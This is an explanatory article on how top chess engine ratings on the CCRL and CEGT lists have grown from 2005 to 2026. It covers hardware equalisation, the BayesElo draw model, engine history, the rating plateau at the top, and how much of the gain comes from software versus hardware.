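# How top chess engine ratings have grown on the CCRL and CEGT lists, and how much is due to software or hardware

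## How the two lists turn games into ratings

A chess engine is a program that searches ahead through possible continuations, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that comes out best. Engines have been far stronger than any human player for many years, so their developers test new versions against other engines. Two volunteer groups, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), do this on a large scale and publish the results as ratings. Both date from 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, and Heinz van Kempen founded CEGT.

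Two decades of ratings seem to be good evidence of how much progress in computing comes from better programs and how much from faster machines. CCRL and CEGT both try to give every engine the same computing power per game, regardless of the year or the volunteer's computer. To the extent they succeed, faster computers cannot raise a rating, and the trend mainly reflects better software.

Both lists are based on millions of games. On 16 May 2026, CCRL's blitz (fast-game) list had 1,961,809 games between 2,782 programs, counting each version of an engine as a separate program (CCRL, 2026). Its slower main list had 1,195,608 games from 23 testers in December 2020 (Banks, 2020). CEGT has played more than a million games at its main time control and more than two million at blitz.

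### Testing conditions

A label such as "40/15" means that each engine has 15 minutes for its first 40 moves, another 15 for the next 40, and so on. CCRL's main list uses 40/15. In its blitz games, each engine now has two minutes plus one second per move. CEGT's main lists use 40/4, 40/20 and 40/120.

CCRL's published conditions remove most of what could help an engine besides its own search and scoring. Engines may not "ponder", or think while the opponent's clock is running. CEGT follows the same rule in most of its lists but keeps one list with pondering on. Under CCRL's conditions, an engine must also play without its own opening book, a file of prepared first moves, and one that cannot switch its book off cannot take part. Both sides instead play from a general book that stops after at most 12 moves each. Testers also turn off learning from earlier games and give both engines the same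 amount of memory for storing positions already searched, with more for engines that run on several processor cores.

A normal CCRL match lasts 30 games, or 60 for an interesting pair, and up to 100 is acceptable. Testers avoid playing one pair too often, because that can distort the ratings, and they avoid pairs whose estimated ratings differ by more than about 400 points. Otherwise, each volunteer decides what to run. Many run "gauntlets", in which a new engine plays a series of established ones. The top entry in the May 2026 blitz list has played 3,086 games, which gives it an error margin of about ten points either way.

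### Reference hardware

The volunteers' computers differ in speed, so the same thinking time would allow more computation on some than on others. Each group therefore picks a reference processor, and its testers adjust the thinking time according to how their computers' speed compares with it.

CCRL's original reference was an AMD Athlon 64 3800+. In January 2007 the group moved to an Athlon 64 X2 4600+, which had the same benchmark result. To calibrate a machine, a tester ran the built-in speed test of an older engine, Crafty 19.17, and noted how many seconds it took. The reference machine took 48 seconds. For the list then called 40/40, the time for 40 moves was

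T = 40 × (seconds taken) / 48 minutes.

A machine that took 55 seconds got 45.8 minutes, which the tester rounded to 46. A machine twice as fast as the reference got 20 minutes.

Today's reference is an Intel i7-4770K, a processor from 2013, and the benchmark is Stockfish 10, a 2018 version of the leading open-source engine. A CCRL tester gave the details in reply to Banks (2020), in *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)*. Stockfish 10's speed test searches exactly 3,939,338 positions, which takes the i7-4770K 2,054 milliseconds, and the time for 40 moves is

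T = 15 × (milliseconds taken) / 2,054 minutes.

In *CCRL Blitz conditions*, Ferdy's older i7-2600K needed 2,903 milliseconds, which works out to about 21 minutes. CEGT works on the same principle. In *CEGT 40/120 Quad testing started*, Van Kempen named an AMD 4200+ as the reference for all CEGT lists. On his faster Intel machine, the longest time control dropped from 120 minutes to 80.

CCRL made the switch at the end of 2019, when it renamed 40/40 as 40/15 and 40/4 as 40/2. Simon noted the new names on 1 January 2020 in *CCRL adapted TC to current hardware*. The main list kept the computing power for each game about the same, because the shorter time applies to a faster processor. The heading of the December 2018 list, which Banks posted in *Stockfish 10 64-bit Gauntlet for CCRL 40/40*, already described 40 minutes on the Athlon as "about 15 minutes on a modern Intel CPU". One reader objected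 that Stockfish 10 on four cores had the same rating before and after the change, although the new chip was much stronger, but a rating should stay the same when computing power is constant. Banks (2020), in *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (8th February 2020)*, answered that only the names had changed.

*Stockfish 10 x64 Level ELO's (WIP)* provides a rough check on this from outside CCRL. It reports that an i7-6700K ran the old Crafty benchmark in 17 seconds, which gives about 14 minutes for 40/40 by CCRL's old formula. The new reference chip, the i7-4770K, is somewhat slower, so its exact equivalent is probably a minute or two above 15. The change therefore kept computing power for the main list equal to within perhaps 10 or 20%.

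The blitz list is less exact than the main one because its time controls have been applied more loosely. Four minutes on the Athlon corresponded to about a minute and a half on the newer chip, but many of the interfaces that run engine matches accept only whole minutes, so CCRL wrote 40/2, which on paper is a third more time. In practice, testers had been rounding all along. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped to develop the engine Komodo, pointed out in *CCRL 40/4 lists updated (11th August 2012)* (2012) that testers in both groups played "40/4" games at 40/3, longer than their own rules required. The blitz list also began moving from 40/2 to two minutes plus one second in January 2020. Kai Laskos, replying to Blass (2020) in *CCRL adapted TC to current hardware*, estimated that 40/2 games were about 15% longer on average. Both engines in a game have the same clock, so much of the effect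 cancels out.

A benchmark equalises machines only for the program that runs it. By January 2024 CCRL was using AVX2 builds of engines wherever they existed. AVX2 instructions let a processor carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits NNUE, the small neural network that Stockfish has used to score positions since 2020 and that many other engines have since adopted. The i7-4770K supports AVX2, but the Athlon did not. Stockfish 10 predates NNUE, so its speed test does not measure how fast a machine runs such a network. Two computers with equal benchmark times may therefore run a modern engine at different speeds, and an NNUE engine would lose far more by going back to the Athlon than Crafty would. The old and new reference hardware are equivalent for older kinds of program, but part of the rating gain of NNUE engines depends on features of newer chips. Measuring that part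 would require matches between builds of one engine with and without AVX2.

The adjustment does not account for extra processor cores. The benchmark uses one core, and Kirill Kryukov of CCRL wrote in the group's forum that an engine's ability to use several "becomes its own advantage which is reflected in the rating". The lists mark such entries 2CPU, 4CPU or 8CPU. An engine on eight cores has up to eight times the computing power of a 1CPU entry, and both can appear in one table. Engines that run on graphics cards are even harder to place, and a CCRL tester called the matter "a minefield" in 2020. A processor benchmark reveals little about a graphics card's speed.

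Critics have also objected to using a fixed reference at all. *CCRL Chess Engine Match Standards. How obsolete are they?* (2019) criticizes the group for still testing to the standard of a 2005 processor. The complaint is fair for someone who wants to know which engine is best on a new computer, but the old standard is the list's main virtue for separating software gains from hardware gains.

### From scores to rating differences

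Ratings on both lists descend from the system that Arpad Elo devised for human players. A win counts one point and a draw half a point. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 200 predicts 76%. CEGT computes its ratings with Ordo, a program by Miguel Ballicora that applies this formula to the whole pool of games at once. It finds the ratings at which the engines' expected scores match their actual ones. A score of 76% corresponds to a 200-point lead whether the engine dropped points through losses or draws.

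CCRL uses BayesElo, by Rémi Coulom, which has separate formulas for wins and losses. Leaving aside the advantage of the white pieces, which evens out when both sides have White equally often, they are

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((drawElo − D)/400))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + 10^((drawElo + D)/400))

and whatever probability remains is the chance of a draw. The parameter drawElo sets how common draws are. Between equals, D is zero, and the default drawElo of 97.3 gives each side a 36.4% chance of winning, which leaves 27% for draws. A drawElo of 192 to 194 makes about half of such games drawn.

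BayesElo then searches for the ratings that make the actual results most probable. In its model, the chance of a draw works out to P(win) × P(loss) × (10^(drawElo/200) − 1), and the last factor is the same for every pair of engines. One draw therefore affects the ratings exactly as one win plus one loss would, whereas in ordinary Elo it takes two draws to do that. Kaufman, answering Vanthoor (2024) in *CCRL rating list*, said it is as if draws counted double.

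Suppose an engine wins 15 games, draws 80 and loses 5. Its score is 55%, and the ordinary formula gives 400 × log10(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points. For BayesElo the match is equivalent to 95 wins and 85 losses. The most probable D satisfies 95 × (1 − P(win)) = 85 × (1 − P(loss)), which gives 26.6 points at the default drawElo.

Finally, BayesElo multiplies the ratings by a scale factor, 4x/(1 + x)², where x = 10^(−drawElo/400). At a drawElo of 200, the factor is 0.730126, the default that Laskos quoted in *Ordo vs. Bayeselo*. The factor is meant to make small rating differences agree with ordinary Elo, and it does so if engines draw as often as drawElo implies. The table gives the results for the same 100 games, without the small correction BayesElo makes for limited data.

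| Method | Draws expected between equals | D before scaling | Scale factor | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo | no prediction | – | – | 34.9 |
| BayesElo, drawElo 97.3 | 27% | 26.6 | 0.925 | 24.6 |
| BayesElo, drawElo 194 | 51% | 39.0 | 0.743 | 29.0 |
| BayesElo, drawElo 406 | 82% | 105.1 | 0.321 | 33.7 |

A drawElo of 406 fits these 100 games exactly, and with it BayesElo nearly agrees with the ordinary formula. So the shrinkage comes mostly from a drawElo that is too low for the games being rated. The shrinkage can be severe. *BayesianElo or Ordo ?* compares two ways of scoring 76%, one with 760,000 wins and 240,000 losses and the other with 520,000 wins and 480,000 draws. Ordo gives 200 points for both, while BayesElo at its default setting gives about 242 for the first and 158 for the second.

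This matters for any estimate of progress, because strong engines draw more. Schröder (2021), who opened that discussion, calculated the gain since 2006 as 585 points from CCRL's data and 778 from CEGT's. The groups also use different opponents and time controls, so the formula may not explain all of the 193-point gap, but it tends to produce a gap in this direction. A CCRL tester replied that one could just as well say Ordo expands ratings, and that both methods had a sound statistical basis. That is a reasonable defence of BayesElo in general, but not of a default that predicts 27% draws for engines that draw most of their games.

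### Breaks in the scale

Both formulas use only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine would not change any prediction, and each group has to choose a level. CCRL began with a scale that looked nothing like human ratings and dropped it because people disliked it. In November 2006, as one of its testers recalled in *Rybka 2.32 on an Athlon 1.2 GHZ could not be that high*, the group took a set of engines that also appeared on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) and matched their average rating there. SSDF had set its own level using games between people and machines, most recently in 2000 with 115 such games. This is the only link between CCRL's ratings and human play, and it is weak. Laskos, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, doubted that even a simple conversion to the ratings of FIDE, the international chess federation,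 would hold for the top engines. We can't tell from a CCRL rating of 3500 how a person rated 2800 would score against that engine.

Both groups shifted their rating scales in 2012. CEGT's list of 12 February set the engine Shredder at 2800, a base that Schüle (2012), in *CEGT - rating lists February 12th 2012*, called "quite new". Later that year, probably in or after May, CCRL took 100 points off every rating. Banks explained in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction* that CCRL's numbers had been too far above those of other lists. But CEGT had meanwhile come down by about 200 points, so the gap between the lists grew from roughly 50 points to 150, as Piotr Cichy complained in a post quoted in the same thread by Adam Hair, also of CCRL. Hair asked whether the group should set the top engine at zero and give up any resemblance to human ratings, an idea one reader disliked.

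Moving the whole list up or down doesn't change the differences between ratings, but changing the scale does. For a time in 2012, CCRL ran BayesElo with the scale factor fixed at 1, which stretched all differences by a factor of about 1.4. In a comparison in *Ordo vs. Bayeselo*, the engines Gull and Vitruvius were 49 points apart under the default setting and 71 under CCRL's. CCRL later went back to the default.

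In April 2023 Kaufman raised the drawElo problem with CCRL. He argued that the default of 97.3 came from games played around 2006 by much weaker engines. He said it compressed the ratings at the top of the list, which might partly explain why CCRL seemed to show no progress there while CEGT did. From the draw rate in CCRL's blitz games, he estimated that 150 to 160 would be more accurate. The testers confirmed that they used the defaults. They had tried a drawElo of about 118 more than ten years earlier, but no one remembered where that number came from. They added that their list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position, showed Stockfish's gains clearly. Gabor Szots of CCRL said the group would gladly use better values but did not know how to obtain them.

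In January 2024, CCRL's testers ran the full 40/15 database through Ordo and found that equal opponents drew 49.59% of their games (*CCRL question re bayeselo*, 2024). They used BayesElo's own option to estimate drawElo from the same database and got 194, which agrees closely with Ordo's result. Within days, CCRL had recalculated all its lists this way, which widened the gap between the top and bottom ratings until it was similar to Ordo's. Marcel Vanthoor, who writes an engine called Rustic, noticed that many weaker engines in the blitz list had lost about 120 points while some at the top had gained, though the programs had not changed. Many of the same engines, also unchanged, had risen by about 70 points shortly before, when CCRL removed games at the old blitz time control.

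A single drawElo value still cannot fit the whole list. A participant called Michel objected in *CCRL question re bayeselo* that BayesElo's predicted draw rate depends only on the rating difference between two engines, although strong engines draw far more often than weak ones. He suggested making drawElo increase linearly with the average rating of the two opponents. CCRL's blitz list of May 2026 supports his objection. Most of the top twenty entries drew between 80 and 90% of their games, while engines rated near 2500 drew about a quarter of theirs. For equally rated engines, a draw rate of 85% corresponds to a drawElo of about 436, and a rate of 25% to about 89. The 2024 recalculation got the overall spread of ratings about right, but it still makes rating gaps too small at the top of the list and too large at the bottom.

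Two engines' ratings are therefore comparable only within one edition of one list. *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4* (Hair, 2013) includes a copy of the CCRL blitz list from 31 March 2013, in which Rybka 4.1 on four cores is 693 points above an old engine called Yace 0.99.87. In the May 2026 edition, the same two programs are 760 points apart. Subtracting an old engine's 2013 rating from a new engine's 2026 rating would mix changes like this one into the apparent progress. A comparison of software should also use 1CPU entries for both engines.

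## What the lists show from 2005 to 2026

The best rating on a single processor core rose by about 1,000 points from 2005 to 2026, an average of roughly 50 a year, but the top ratings on both lists have hardly changed since about 2021. The table gives a leading engine for each period. Its rows come from different lists and editions, so the growth rates further down are based on other comparisons, each within a single edition.

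| Period | Engine | Cores | Rating | List and edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Fruit 2.1 | 1 | 2693 | CCRL blitz, 2016 |
| 2006–2010 | Rybka 3 | 4 | 3192 | CEGT 40/20, November 2009 |
| 2010–2013 | Houdini 4 | 4 | 3326 | CCRL (probably blitz), October 2015 |
| 2014–2016 | Komodo 9.2 | 4 | 3406 | CCRL (probably blitz), October 2015 |
| 2014–2016 | Stockfish 6 | 4 | 3386 | CCRL (probably blitz), October 2015 |
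| 2022 | Stockfish 15 | 1 | 3528 | CCRL 40/15, May 2022 |
| 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 1 | 3612 | CEGT 40/20, February 2026 |
| 2026 | Reckless 0.9.0 | 1 | 3612 | CEGT 40/20, March 2026 |
| 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 8 | 3792 | CCRL blitz, May 2026 |

### Fruit, Rybka and Houdini

Fruit, by Fabien Letouzey, combined a simple scoring function with a robust search and came second at the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship. Letouzey published the source code up to version 2.1, and many later programs grew out of it. *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, by fierz, gives Fruit's 2016 rating as 2693, 85 points above Ruffian, one of the best engines of 2003.

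Vasik Rajlich's Rybka appeared in December 2005. In CEGT's November 2009 edition, the 32-bit version of Rybka 1.0 Beta is rated 2816, level with a Fruit version from November 2005. The 32-bit version of Rybka 3, released in 2008, is rated 3055, a gain of 239 points in under three years. The 64-bit version of Rybka 3 is rated 3103 on one core, while its closest rival, Naum 4, is rated 3099 on four. Rybka's better software roughly offset Naum's three extra cores.

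Some of this progress came from reusing other engines' work. Rajlich said he had gone through Fruit's source code and taken many things from it, and in 2011 the International Computer Games Association disqualified Rybka for plagiarising Fruit and Crafty.

Robert Houdart's Houdini took the lead in 2010 and held it for most of the next three years. *Rating List* (2015), a blog's copy of a CCRL list, lists Houdini 4 at 3326 on four cores, 129 points above Rybka 4.1. By then Komodo and Stockfish had both overtaken it. Komodo 9.2 led Stockfish 6 by 20 points and had beaten it 43.5–40.5 in 84 games. CCRL gave a 94.8% probability that Komodo was the stronger engine.

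### Fishtest

Stockfish began in 2008 as an offshoot of another open-source engine, Glaurung. In CEGT's 2009 edition, Stockfish 1.2 was 271 points behind Rybka 3 on one core. It caught up quickly, and then its gains slowed. *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2022) lists ratings for nearly every Stockfish release, all from the edition of 21 May 2022. On one core, version 1.7.1, from 2010, has 3007 points and version 2.3.1, from September 2012, has 3075, a gain of 68 points in about two and a half years.

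In 2013 Gary Linscott set up Fishtest, in which volunteers' computers play a proposed version of Stockfish against the current one. The developers adopt a change if the new version scores well enough. Most successful changes add only one or two rating points, so the tests need many games. A two-point lead raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.3%. If half the games are draws, it takes about 60,000 games for that lead to be twice the random error.

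Stockfish 5 came out in 2014, after a little over a year of Fishtest. It is rated 114 points above version 2.3.1 on one core and 130 points above it on four. The timing suggests that Fishtest was responsible for the gain, but the ratings can't show how much came from better testing and how much from contributors' new ideas.

Fishtest also makes it harder to separate software progress from hardware progress. CCRL and CEGT equalise the computing power an engine uses during a game, but not the power its developers use to improve it. The volunteers could not have played so many test games without cheap, fast computers, but the resulting rating gains appear on the lists as software progress.

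### Leela and NNUE

For most of this period, people wrote the rules that engines used to score positions, such as the value of a knight or of a well-protected king, and then tuned the numbers. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project from 2018 modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, instead learned to evaluate positions by training a large neural network on games it played against itself. The network estimates who is winning and which moves are worth examining further. It is slow to run, so Leela examines far fewer positions than Stockfish and needs a graphics card to compete.

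Both lists put Leela in the same table as engines that run on CPUs, without equalising the hardware. They usually name the graphics card or software used to run Leela. In June 2020, CEGT rated Leela at 3514 and Stockfish 11 on eight cores at 3515. CCRL's May 2026 blitz list rates a version of Leela on an RTX 2080 graphics card at 3703.

A graphics card makes Leela much stronger. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (Banks) gives a rating of 3467 on the Fischer random list for a Leela running on a processor alone. Six months later, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives 4080 for a newer Leela with an RTX 5050. Some of the 613-point gap comes from the newer program and network.

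Testing Leela is also slow. A CEGT tester said in 2020 that a 100-game match between ordinary engines took 27 or 28 hours with five games running at once, whereas Leela could play only one game at a time. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026), Jonathan Rosenthal asked whether Ed Schröder's test had made 16 copies of Leela share one graphics card. Schröder questioned the hardware of the Top Chess Engine Championship, where Stockfish can use up to 512 processor threads and Leela has eight RTX 5090 cards. Stockfish had won the last six finals between them. The participants in the discussion had no agreed way to equate processor power with graphics card power, and without one Leela's rating can't count as evidence of software progress alone.

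Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, brought learned evaluation to ordinary processors. Its network, NNUE, has a very large first layer, but a chess move changes only a few of that layer's inputs, so the engine updates the previous result and fully recomputes only the small layers that follow. According to SPEC's processor benchmark description, *706.stockfish_r*, this shortcut and low-precision arithmetic let the engine keep searching millions of positions per second.

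The measured gain between two engine versions depends on the rating list and the thinking time. In a reply to Uski (2021), in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, Schröder compared Stockfish 11 and 12 on several lists. Stockfish 12 was 43 points ahead on CCRL's main list and 95 ahead on CEGT's. Kaufman attributed the low CCRL figure to how BayesElo treats draws. Computer Chess Index (2026) puts the gain from Stockfish 11 to 12 at 168 points with a short time control, 105 with a long one and 90 with a very long one.

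Leela has since contributed directly to Stockfish's strength. According to Stockfish (2026), the developers trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. This lets a network fast enough to run on a processor learn from Leela's slower evaluations. The heavy computation takes place before the game, and neither list counts it.

Komodo adopted NNUE too, under the name Dragon. KomodoDragon 2.5 led CEGT's four-core ratings in 2021 with 3584. Dragon 3.3 is still seventh on CCRL's blitz list of May 2026, with 3763 on eight cores. On the Fischer random list of September 2026 it is 17th, 95 points behind Stockfish 18.

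### Growth per year

The table below uses engines from the same edition with the same number of cores. The release date of Ruffian 2.1.0 is approximate.

| Edition | Cores | Older engine | Newer engine | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL blitz, 2016 | 1 | Fruit 2.1 (2005) | Stockfish (2016) | 553 | 50 |
| CCRL blitz, May 2026 | 4 | Rybka 4.1 (2011) | Houdini 6 (2017) | 308 | 47 |
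| CCRL blitz, May 2026 | 1 | Ruffian 2.1.0 (about 2004) | Reckless 0.9.0 (2026) | 1,141 | about 53 |
| CCRL 40/15, May 2022 | 1 | Stockfish 1.01 (2008) | Stockfish 15 (2022) | 782 | 58 |
| CCRL 40/15, May 2022 | 1 | Stockfish 2.3.1 (2012) | Stockfish 11 (2020) | 355 | 48 |
| CCRL 40/15, May 2022 | 1 | Stockfish 12 (2020) | Stockfish 15 (2022) | 56 | 34 |

Stockfish's gain of 58 points a year overstates progress at the top, because its first versions were far behind the leader. The Ruffian figure has a similar problem. Fruit was 85 points above an earlier version of Ruffian in the 2016 edition, and subtracting that difference leaves a gain of about 1,050 points from Fruit to Reckless, or 50 a year. This estimate is rough because it applies a difference from one edition to another.

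In late 2024, Banks put the improvement at 950 points, or 53 a year, in *Progress over the last 18 years*. He measured from Spike 1.1, which was rated 2690 and had won CCRL's first amateur championship in 2006, to Stockfish 17 on one core. But Spike was not the strongest engine of 2006. In CEGT's November 2009 list, the 64-bit version of Rybka 1.1 on one core is 138 points above Spike 1.2, a later version than the one Banks used, on two cores.

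Starting from Rybka would therefore cut the gain to about 810 points, or 45 a year. Another member of CCRL replied to Banks that CEGT put the improvement at more than 1,100 points, which the same correction reduces to about 960, or 53 a year. Both results are approximate because the correction comes from ratings that CEGT calculated with an older program, EloStat, which Kaufman criticised for averaging the ratings of an engine's opponents.

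Some of the growth also reflects the move from 32-bit to 64-bit programs. A chessboard has 64 squares, so a 64-bit processor can store one yes-or-no fact about every square in a single number. The 64-bit version of Rybka 3 was rated 48 points above the 32-bit version on CEGT's list, and the difference for Stockfish 2.3.1 was 37 points on CCRL's list. CCRL's original Athlon 64 could already run 64-bit programs, so the gain on that reference hardware came from software. It would not have been available on the older chips of the early 2000s.

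### The standings in 2026

Stockfish 17.1 leads CCRL's blitz list of 16 May 2026 with a rating of 3792 on eight cores. Torch v4 has 3785, Obsidian 16.0 has 3778 and PlentyChess 6.0.2 has 3775, also on eight cores. Reckless 0.9.0, running on one core, is only 26 points behind Stockfish.

On CEGT's 40/20 list, Stockfish 18 had 3612 points in February and Reckless 0.9.0 had the same in March, each on one core with an error margin of 11 points. Obsidian 16.0 had 3595 and Alexandria 9.0 had 3588. The list now uses a time control of ten minutes plus five seconds per move. It is the only list CEGT still updates. The group stopped the last of its other lists in 2025, including its main blitz list, which lacked an administrator.

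CCRL's lists for shuffled starting positions have their own scales, so a rating of 4100 in Fischer random does not mean that an engine plays 300 points better there than in ordinary chess. In September 2026, Reckless 0.9.0 led the Fischer random list with 4101, ahead of Stockfish 18 with 4093, and Stockfish 18 led the Chess324 list by 3829 to 3822 over Reckless. Chess324 leaves the kings and rooks on their usual squares and shuffles the other pieces behind the pawns, separately for each side.

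Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026. CCRL started its one-core test that day and planned to start the four-core test the following Thursday, so that week's lists have no rating for it.

### Why the top is flat

CEGT rated Stockfish 14 at 3585 in 2021 and Stockfish 18 at 3612 in 2026. The two ratings come from different editions of the list, but 27 points in more than four years is still very little. On CCRL's blitz list, Stockfish 16 had 3804 on eight cores in March 2024, and the newer Stockfish 17.1 had a slightly lower 3792 in May 2026.

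The main reason is draws. From a balanced opening, an engine that makes no serious mistakes will almost always draw, however strong its opponent is. In CEGT's 2009 edition, Rybka 3 drew 35% of its games on one core. In *CCRL draw percentage?*, clumma counted 49% for Komodo 8 (2014) and 57% for Stockfish 6 (2015). Reckless 0.9.0 drew 89.9% of its games on the blitz list of May 2026. Draw rates also depend on the opponents, but they have clearly risen.

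Draws put a ceiling on the rating difference that a match can show. If a share d of the games are draws and the stronger engine wins all the others, its score is 1 − d/2, and its lead under the ordinary Elo formula is

400 × log10((1 − d/2) / (d/2)).

With 90% draws, the limit is 35 points. Reckless nearly reached it, scoring 54.8% over 1,590 games, which works out to about 157 wins and only four losses. An engine that never lost would have looked barely stronger unless it also won more games.

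This ceiling reduces the measured gains from hardware as well as software. In CCRL's May 2022 edition, Stockfish 1.7.1 gained 94 points from running on four cores instead of one. Stockfish 8 gained 74, and Stockfish 15 gained 12.

In a 2022 reply to Banks, Kaufman pointed out that Stockfish had gained only three points on four cores between versions 13 and 15. He estimated that the next 60 would take about forty years. At a rate of three points every 14 months, they would take about 23 years, but the error margins are so much larger than three points that neither estimate is reliable. Kaufman concluded that games between top engines under these conditions were "almost a certain draw" and called for new ways to measure progress. Uri Blass thought another 60 points were possible in normal chess, because Stockfish was not doing enough to beat weaker engines and could set traps for them. If Blass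 is right, part of the plateau comes from how Stockfish plays rather than from a limit of the game.

Unbalanced openings avoid the problem. The testers choose positions in which White has a clear advantage but not a certain win, and the engines play each one twice, changing sides. If both win with White, the pair is tied. A stronger engine can win the pair by winning with White and drawing with Black. Pohl (2026) tested Stockfish this way, with 30 minutes plus five seconds per move on one core. White won 9,835 of the 27,000 games and Black won 40. Stockfish 19 rated 30 points above Stockfish 18 and 94 above Stockfish 16, released in June 2023. The 94-point gain is about 29 points a year, in a period when the CCRL and CEGT ratings were almost flat.

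Stockfish's developers reported that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. They linked the two figures to separate tests and did not name the openings in the announcement. The openings were probably unbalanced, since Pohl notes that Fishtest previously used the same unbalanced collection as his own tests. Both figures come from self-play, which usually shows larger gains than play against a varied field. For Stockfish 15, the developers reported a gain of 36 points over version 14. In CCRL's May 2022 edition, that gain is 31 points on one core and only 1 point on four cores.

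CCRL's members have disagreed about what to do. In a discussion of CCRL's lists in March 2024, Jouni Uski pointed out that five Stockfish releases from 14.1 to 16.1 were within 22 points of each other at blitz. A member who posts as Modern Times called it pointless to keep testing the top engines "in the traditional way". He preferred Fischer random chess, which needs no opening book, and guessed that switching from one balanced book to another could change a result by ten points. Banks answered that anything else would "skew and invalidate all of our testing", and added that Pohl had kept his results from unbalanced openings on a separate list for good reason. Modern Times replied that Banks had misunderstood him.

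Banks has the better argument about the historical record. Ratings from unbalanced openings would stretch the gaps between top engines, and mixing them with older results would create a jump unrelated to better play. But Modern Times is right that the ordinary lists no longer distinguish the best engines well. Separate lists for other starting positions avoid the conflict, although shuffling the pieces does not solve the problem of draws. For *Reckless 0.8 in FRC chess*, Uski played 200 games of Fischer random between Stockfish 17.1 and Reckless 0.8. Stockfish won 16, Reckless won 14, and 170 were drawn.

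## Matches that vary the computing power

CCRL and CEGT hold computing power fixed, so their ratings can't show how many points faster computers have added. To measure that, testers run matches in which the computing power varies. They can usually do this without an old computer by cutting the thinking time, because halving it has about the same effect as halving the computer's speed. They can also cap the number of positions, or nodes, that an engine searches per move.

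Some of these experiments keep the engine the same and measure *Elo per doubling*, the rating it gains from twice the time or nodes. Others match an old engine against a new one and measure the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more computing power the old engine needs to score 50%. A factor of 32 is five doublings. A 50% score means a rating difference of zero under any formula, so this measure avoids the arguments about BayesElo and draws.

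Neither method works when one side wins every game. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) ran a recent Stockfish against Rebel 6.0, an engine from the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows only that the gap is very large. Testers therefore handicap the stronger engine or add up a series of smaller gaps. In *Hardware vs Software*, michiguel compared adding up smaller gaps to measuring a building one storey at a time.

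### Diminishing returns

The more an engine already searches, the less it gains from another doubling of computing power. The table gives the gain per doubling for Stockfish 8, from Hippke (2021), *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and for Houdini 3, from the discussion below that post. Stockfish's node counts differ slightly from those in the first column.

| Nodes per move (thousands) | Houdini 3 | Stockfish 8 |
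|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 280 | 335 |
| 8 to 16 | 237 | 201 |
| 16 to 32 | 208 | 277 |
| 32 to 64 | 179 | 86 |
| 64 to 128 | 156 | 175 |
| 128 to 256 | 136 | 53 |
| 256 to 512 | 134 | 67 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 115 | 108 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 93 | 35 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 79 | 28 |

Houdini's gain falls at every step. Stockfish's falls overall but irregularly, probably because Hippke limited the time rather than the nodes, and the lowest settings allow less than a thousandth of a second per move. Stockfish gained only 20 and 14 points from two further doublings.

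Weaker engines gain more from extra thinking time. *Time odds matches* (2021) reports 35,750 games, most of them between copies of one engine with different thinking times. Doubling the time from one second per move to two added 121 rating points for Fruit 2.1, 88 for Stockfish 11 and 38 for Stockfish 14. Doubling it from eight seconds to 16, which is close to CCRL's 40/15, added 112, 54 and 24. At that last setting, Fruit drew 44% of its games and Stockfish 14 drew 89%. Ten doublings at these last rates would add more than 1,100 points for Fruit but 240 for Stockfish 14. Any estimate of hardware's contribution therefore depends heavily on the engine tested.

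In *The future of computer chess* (2025), John Kominek measured how the ratings of five Stockfish versions rise as they search more nodes. He used Chess324 starting positions and matched the ratings to CCRL's 40/15 list. At the steepest point of each curve, doubling the nodes added 100 points for version 1.31, 150 for version 5, 229 for version 11 and 319 for version 16. So newer versions make better use of extra nodes, at least at low node counts. Kominek saw an upper limit near 4000, because engines that make about one mistake in 1,000 moves draw nearly all their games against each other.

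Kominek concluded that software had added much more strength than faster hardware had. At 65,536 nodes per move, version 16 leads version 1.31 by more than version 1.31 would gain from ten more doublings of the node count. Kominek equated ten doublings with about 20 years of hardware progress. The test does not measure how well an engine manages its clock, and the work per node has changed by a factor of about two. The comparison also depends on the node count, because the curves flatten as they approach the limit.

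### Crafty from 1995 to 2010

Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, reached the opposite conclusion in *Final results* (2010). He ran Crafty 10.18, from 1995, and Crafty 23.4, his strongest version at the time, on the same hardware against the same opponents, with 30,000 games in each run. The newer version rated 360 points higher.

To estimate the hardware gain, Hyatt compared Crafty's speed on a 90 MHz Pentium, 20,000 nodes per second, with its speed on a six-core Intel i7, 30 million. Six cores make a search less than six times as effective because they repeat some of each other's work. He estimated the real speedup from N cores as 1 + 0.7 × (N − 1), or 4.5 for six cores. This reduced the i7's effective speed to 22.5 million nodes per second, a little over 1,000 times the Pentium's, or ten doublings.

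Hyatt then gave Crafty 10.18 half its normal time, and its rating fell by 76 points. Halving the time again lowered it by another 88. At roughly 80 points per doubling, ten doublings would add about 800 points, so he attributed two-thirds of Crafty's progress to hardware and one-third to software. He wrote that he didn't "particularly trust" either total but was reasonably sure of the ratio.

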